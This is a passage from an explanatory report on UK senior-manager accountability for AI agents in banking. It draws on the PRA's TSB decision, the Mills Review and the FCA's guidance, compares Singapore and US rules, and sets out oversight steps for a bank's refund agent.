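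The technical causes were mostly mistakes in configuration, capacity and coding. The PRA did not expect Abarca to find those himself, but it held him responsible for how well he had tested what the supplier told him. A manager whose bank rents an AI model would therefore have a weak defence if she said only that she could not see inside it. A good contract would not be enough either. The suppliers' contracts met the PRA's outsourcing rules, but the PRA did not accept this as a reason to rely on the suppliers' confirmations.

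Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* notes that the PRA's findings concerned Abarca's own conduct. The law firm considers it an open question whether a senior manager could also be liable for misconduct by subordinates. If the regulators keep to the approach they took with Abarca, a manager would answer for how she oversaw an AI agent, not for each wrong payment it made.

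### Applying the regime to AI

British banks lead their European rivals in trials of AI agents that deal with customers, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). The FCA's Jessica Rusu said the regulator would use the senior managers regime to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing.

That left managers unsure how much they had to know. A chief operating officer could read a summary of the vendor's tests, commission her own, or try to understand the model in detail, and the rules do not specify which is enough. In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise financial policy, asked the FCA for guidance by the end of the year, including on the assurance senior managers must have about AI.

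HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some in the industry object to holding managers accountable for AI they do not fully understand, arguing that this is unduly burdensome. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect managers to understand the AI in their area. Whether they can do so depends partly on what "understand" means. Nobody can trace how a large language model reaches each answer, so a rule that required this would in effect ban these models. But a manager can know what an agent is allowed to do, how often it was wrong in tests, and who ran those tests.

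#### The Mills Review

*The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), requested by the FCA's board, examines how AI could change retail financial services by 2030. It draws on 140 written submissions, and the FCA published it on 6 July. Mills finds the regulatory framework sound overall, but thinks the senior managers regime will come under strain as AI becomes more autonomous. The table gives his assessment at each level.

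| Person's role | What the AI does | How the senior managers regime copes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Serves as a tool | Works well |
| Collaborator | Plans and works with the person | Works well |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the person decides | Works well, but people may need to challenge the AI's advice |
| Approver | Prepares actions for the person to authorise | Becomes more complex, because oversight is harder |
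| Observer | Acts within limits while the person monitors it | Comes under pressure, because meaningful human control is hard to demonstrate |

The names match Feng and colleagues' five levels, but a "consultant" here makes the decision, whereas in their scale the agent leads and asks the person for advice. The refund agent works at the two most difficult levels.

Mills writes that even at the highest level, accountability "remains clear but harder to exercise". The bank still has a form naming the responsible manager, but the model may have changed since she last saw test results, and part of the system may belong to a supplier's supplier. He worries about a gap between what the AI did and the regulator's ability to find who was responsible in practice. The gap could narrow if future models are less opaque, or if better testing tools make it easier for managers to take reasonable steps.

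He also gives a reason to keep the regime. A firm racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of growing quickly, but a manager is less likely to see the loss of her career that way.

He recommends that the FCA clarify how managers can show that they have taken reasonable steps when systems act with more autonomy. No firm that responded wanted to change the regime's model of accountability, though many wanted to know how to comply with it. None of his seven recommendations creates a new senior manager role for AI. Addleshaw Goddard reports that the regulators had already told MPs they saw no need for a dedicated role, and it expects attention to fall on the manager in charge of operations.

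Leaving out the new role was probably right. A "head of AI" would answer for agents in lending, payments and complaints without running any of those businesses, and the managers who did run them could blame her. Without that role, though, when an agent works across several areas, each senior manager may think another is responsible for it. The bank can prevent this by naming the agent in one manager's statement of responsibilities.

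### The FCA's guide

The FCA published its guidance, *AI in financial services* (2026), on 19 October 2026, before the MPs' deadline. The web page gives examples of good and poor practice, drawn from the FCA's supervision of firms and from the schemes in which it helps them test AI. The guidance concentrates on treatment of customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience, according to LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), a report from the law firm Latham & Watkins. The FCA also warns firms about "overreliance" on AI providers (O’Hanlon, *FCA guidance warns about ‘overreliance’ on AI providers*, 2026). TSB made the same kind of mistake in relying on SABIS.

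Lawyers disagree about how much the guide helps. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each of their uses of AI with the examples and prepare evidence that they meet the FCA's expectations. BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) argues that the guide sheds little light on what those expectations are. A manager can learn from examples that one bank's testing was good and another's was poor, but she still has to guess where between the two a regulator would decide that she had failed.

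Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority has found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 financial companies, and that lawyers expect it to respond with closer supervision and enforcement. Law firms benefit from such warnings because worried managers pay for legal advice.

On 24 November the FCA added a page on agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). It addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms, so the regulator is looking beyond the banks whose managers it can fine.

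### Singapore and the United States

In Singapore, the guidelines that hold financial institutions accountable for third-party AI take effect on 7 October 2027, a year after the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued them. Under the guidelines, institutions should also set clear accountabilities for AI. MAS plans to consult separately on agents in 2027, so a bank may have to follow the general guidelines before it knows exactly what MAS wants for agents. It can already try the checkpoints in SAFR, a voluntary framework for checking an agent's actions before the agent takes them.

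Singapore's AI guidelines deal mainly with the institution, whereas the British regime allows regulators to penalise individuals. Singapore has separate guidelines on individual accountability, which ask firms to identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions. Breaching a guideline from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is not an offence in itself, but MAS can take the breach into account when it assesses the firm.

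American bank regulators approach the subject through "model risk", the danger that a bank will lose money or make bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. Their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, made each model's owner accountable for its use and performance. Owners had to make sure that the bank developed and used their models properly, that the models went through validation and approval, and that the people checking them got the information they needed. Owners also had to report new or changed models promptly.

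The duties that the American bank guidance SR 11-7 gave a model's owner are close to what an agent's owner should do. But the guidance defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which clearly covers a credit score but is a poor fit for an agent that reads a complaint and sends money. The regulators replaced the guidance in April 2026 and left generative and agentic AI out of the new version's scope. An American bank therefore has to decide for itself which of the owner's duties to apply to an agent. It still has its other legal duties, such as those to its customers.

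International standards may eventually reduce these differences. In June 2026 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, proposed 12 "sound practices" to help senior managers adopt AI, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

### Reasonable steps for a bank's agent

Suppose a British bank uses an agent like the retailer's to refund disputed fees and card payments. The agent handles 1,000 requests a day, and the vendor replaces the underlying model every four months. The bank's chief operating officer is the senior manager responsible for this area. The middle column of the table comes from the PRA's decision on TSB or the Mills Review. The last column is inference about what those statements could mean for this agent.

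| Step | What the regulator or the Review said | What it might mean here (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence before launch | PRA: do not rely on a supplier's confirmation without investigating or challenging it | The bank tests the agent on its own past cases |
| Limits | Mills: have controls that detect when a system moves outside expected bounds | The payment system enforces a maximum refund and a daily total |
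| Monitoring | Mills: keep testing once the system is in operation | Staff check a sample of refunds and refusals every week |
| Changes by the vendor | PRA: reassess a supplier's abilities on an ongoing basis, including after problems | The bank retests before each new model goes live |
| Escalation | PRA: the board's papers left out the supplier's letter | The board sees the test results, including the bad ones |
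| Power to stop | Mills: have processes that respond to problems found in operation | The chief operating officer can halt the agent at any hour |

The PRA's statements come from a decision to punish someone over an IT migration, not over AI. Mills wrote about AI, but his points are non-binding recommendations to the FCA.

#### Evidence before launch

A vendor's statement that its agent is "ready for banking" has the same weakness as SABIS's letter. The chief operating officer needs to know what the vendor tested, on whose customers, and what failed.

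Her own tests can also miss rare mistakes. If the agent makes no serious mistake, such as sending money to a fraudster, in 300 past cases, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. With 1,000 requests a day, that would be ten a day. To be equally confident that the rate is at most one a day, she would need about 3,000 cases without a serious mistake. If the bank has only 300 suitable cases, she can start with a lower limit on each refund and raise it as the evidence grows.

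#### When the vendor changes the model

After four months, the vendor replaces the model, and the bank's test results are for a system it no longer uses. Mills notes that traditional validation, which checks a model at one point in time, does not always work well for general-purpose AI.

The bank could run the same 3,000 cases through the new model and compare its decisions with the old one's. If they differ in 4% of cases, a clerk has 120 to review. At five minutes each, that is only ten hours of work, three times a year. But this works only if the contract requires the vendor to give notice and keep the old model available in the meantime.

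A large vendor may refuse. The bank could then run the same 100 cases every morning and investigate if the decisions suddenly change. This would catch a big change within a day but could easily miss a rare fault. If the manager knows that the vendor changes its model without notice and does nothing, she is in much the same position as Abarca was after the early problems with SABIS.

#### Escalation and stopping

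The chief operating officer cannot read every weekly check, so the bank has to decide which results reach her. It might tell the agent's owner to call her the same day if any payment goes to a fraudster or if wrong refunds double. She should give the board the evidence as well as her conclusion. A director who had read SABIS's letter might have asked why some tests were unfinished.

Banks have an extra reason to test whether they can stop an agent in practice. They must already identify the services whose disruption could seriously harm customers, and set a limit on how long each can be down. If refunds belong to one of these services and the bank can cope without the agent for only two days, the manager can switch it off for no more than two days. To keep it off longer, she needs trained staff or a second system to take over. A second agent built on the same vendor's model would be a poor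 backup because it could fail at the same time.

In *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Skadden advise firms to map their "autonomy footprint", meaning where their AI acts on its own. This is a useful place to start, because a senior manager can hardly take reasonable steps over an agent that the firm has not identified.

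Even if a manager did all this, her agent would still sometimes pay the wrong person. She would have a good defence on the reasoning in the TSB case, because the PRA judged how Abarca had overseen the supplier and did not demand a perfect result. A regulator might expect more where customers cannot easily get their money back.

### Does personal liability make managers more careful?

Supporters of the regime say a manager takes more care when her own money and career are at risk. Critics say she mostly collects documents to protect herself, and avoids useful technology. The evaluations of the British regime offer some support for both views.

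In its 2020 evaluation, the PRA reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved how individuals behaved. But the firms were answering their own regulator, and they described behaviour rather than counting failures. A year earlier, an FCA review of banks had found that many could not explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business, which suggests that some staff had completed the training without learning much from it. In 2025 the government proposed reforms intended to halve the regime's burden on firms, so it evidently accepted part of the complaint about paperwork.

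The TSB failure happened two years after the regime began, at a bank where the responsible manager had a clear written role. The threat of a fine did not prevent the failure, although Abarca had helped to delay the migration. One failure does not show that the threat is useless, because nobody can count the migrations that worried managers delayed until they were safe.

Penalties under the regime are also slow and rare. Macfarlanes reported that the FCA had 47 open investigations into senior managers in April 2022, and an investigation can end without any penalty. Abarca's case took five years from the failure to the fine. In that time, the bank's vendor would have replaced the refund agent's model about 15 times. The approval process and the statement of responsibilities probably improve day-to-day behaviour more than the prospect of a fine years later, because the manager learns from them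 on her first day what she will have to explain.

Many British banks are trying out AI agents, so there is little sign that the regime has deterred them from using AI. The Star attributes their lead partly to the FCA's testing schemes, which may offset some of the managers' caution. A trial also carries much less risk than a full launch. Respondents to the Mills Review said clearer guidance on reasonable steps could give firms more confidence to adopt autonomous AI, which suggests they worry more about not knowing the standard than about being held to it. Their view is not neutral, because they would benefit from a lenient standard.

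On this evidence, the regime is good at establishing who has to explain a failure, and may well make managers more careful. The evidence that it prevents failures is weak. Regulators applied the regime to banks, insurers and other firms at different times, so researchers could compare them, but other rules changed over the same years.

Paperwork and care are also harder to separate than either side suggests. TSB had a letter from its supplier, confirmations from the supplier's suppliers and a signed statement from Abarca, but none of these led anyone to stop the migration. A bank's board could ask a manager what she did differently because of one document in her file. If a retest led her to hold back a new model for a week, the document was worth writing. The retailer's directors can ask Marsh the same question about her weekly checks, without waiting for a regulator to require it.
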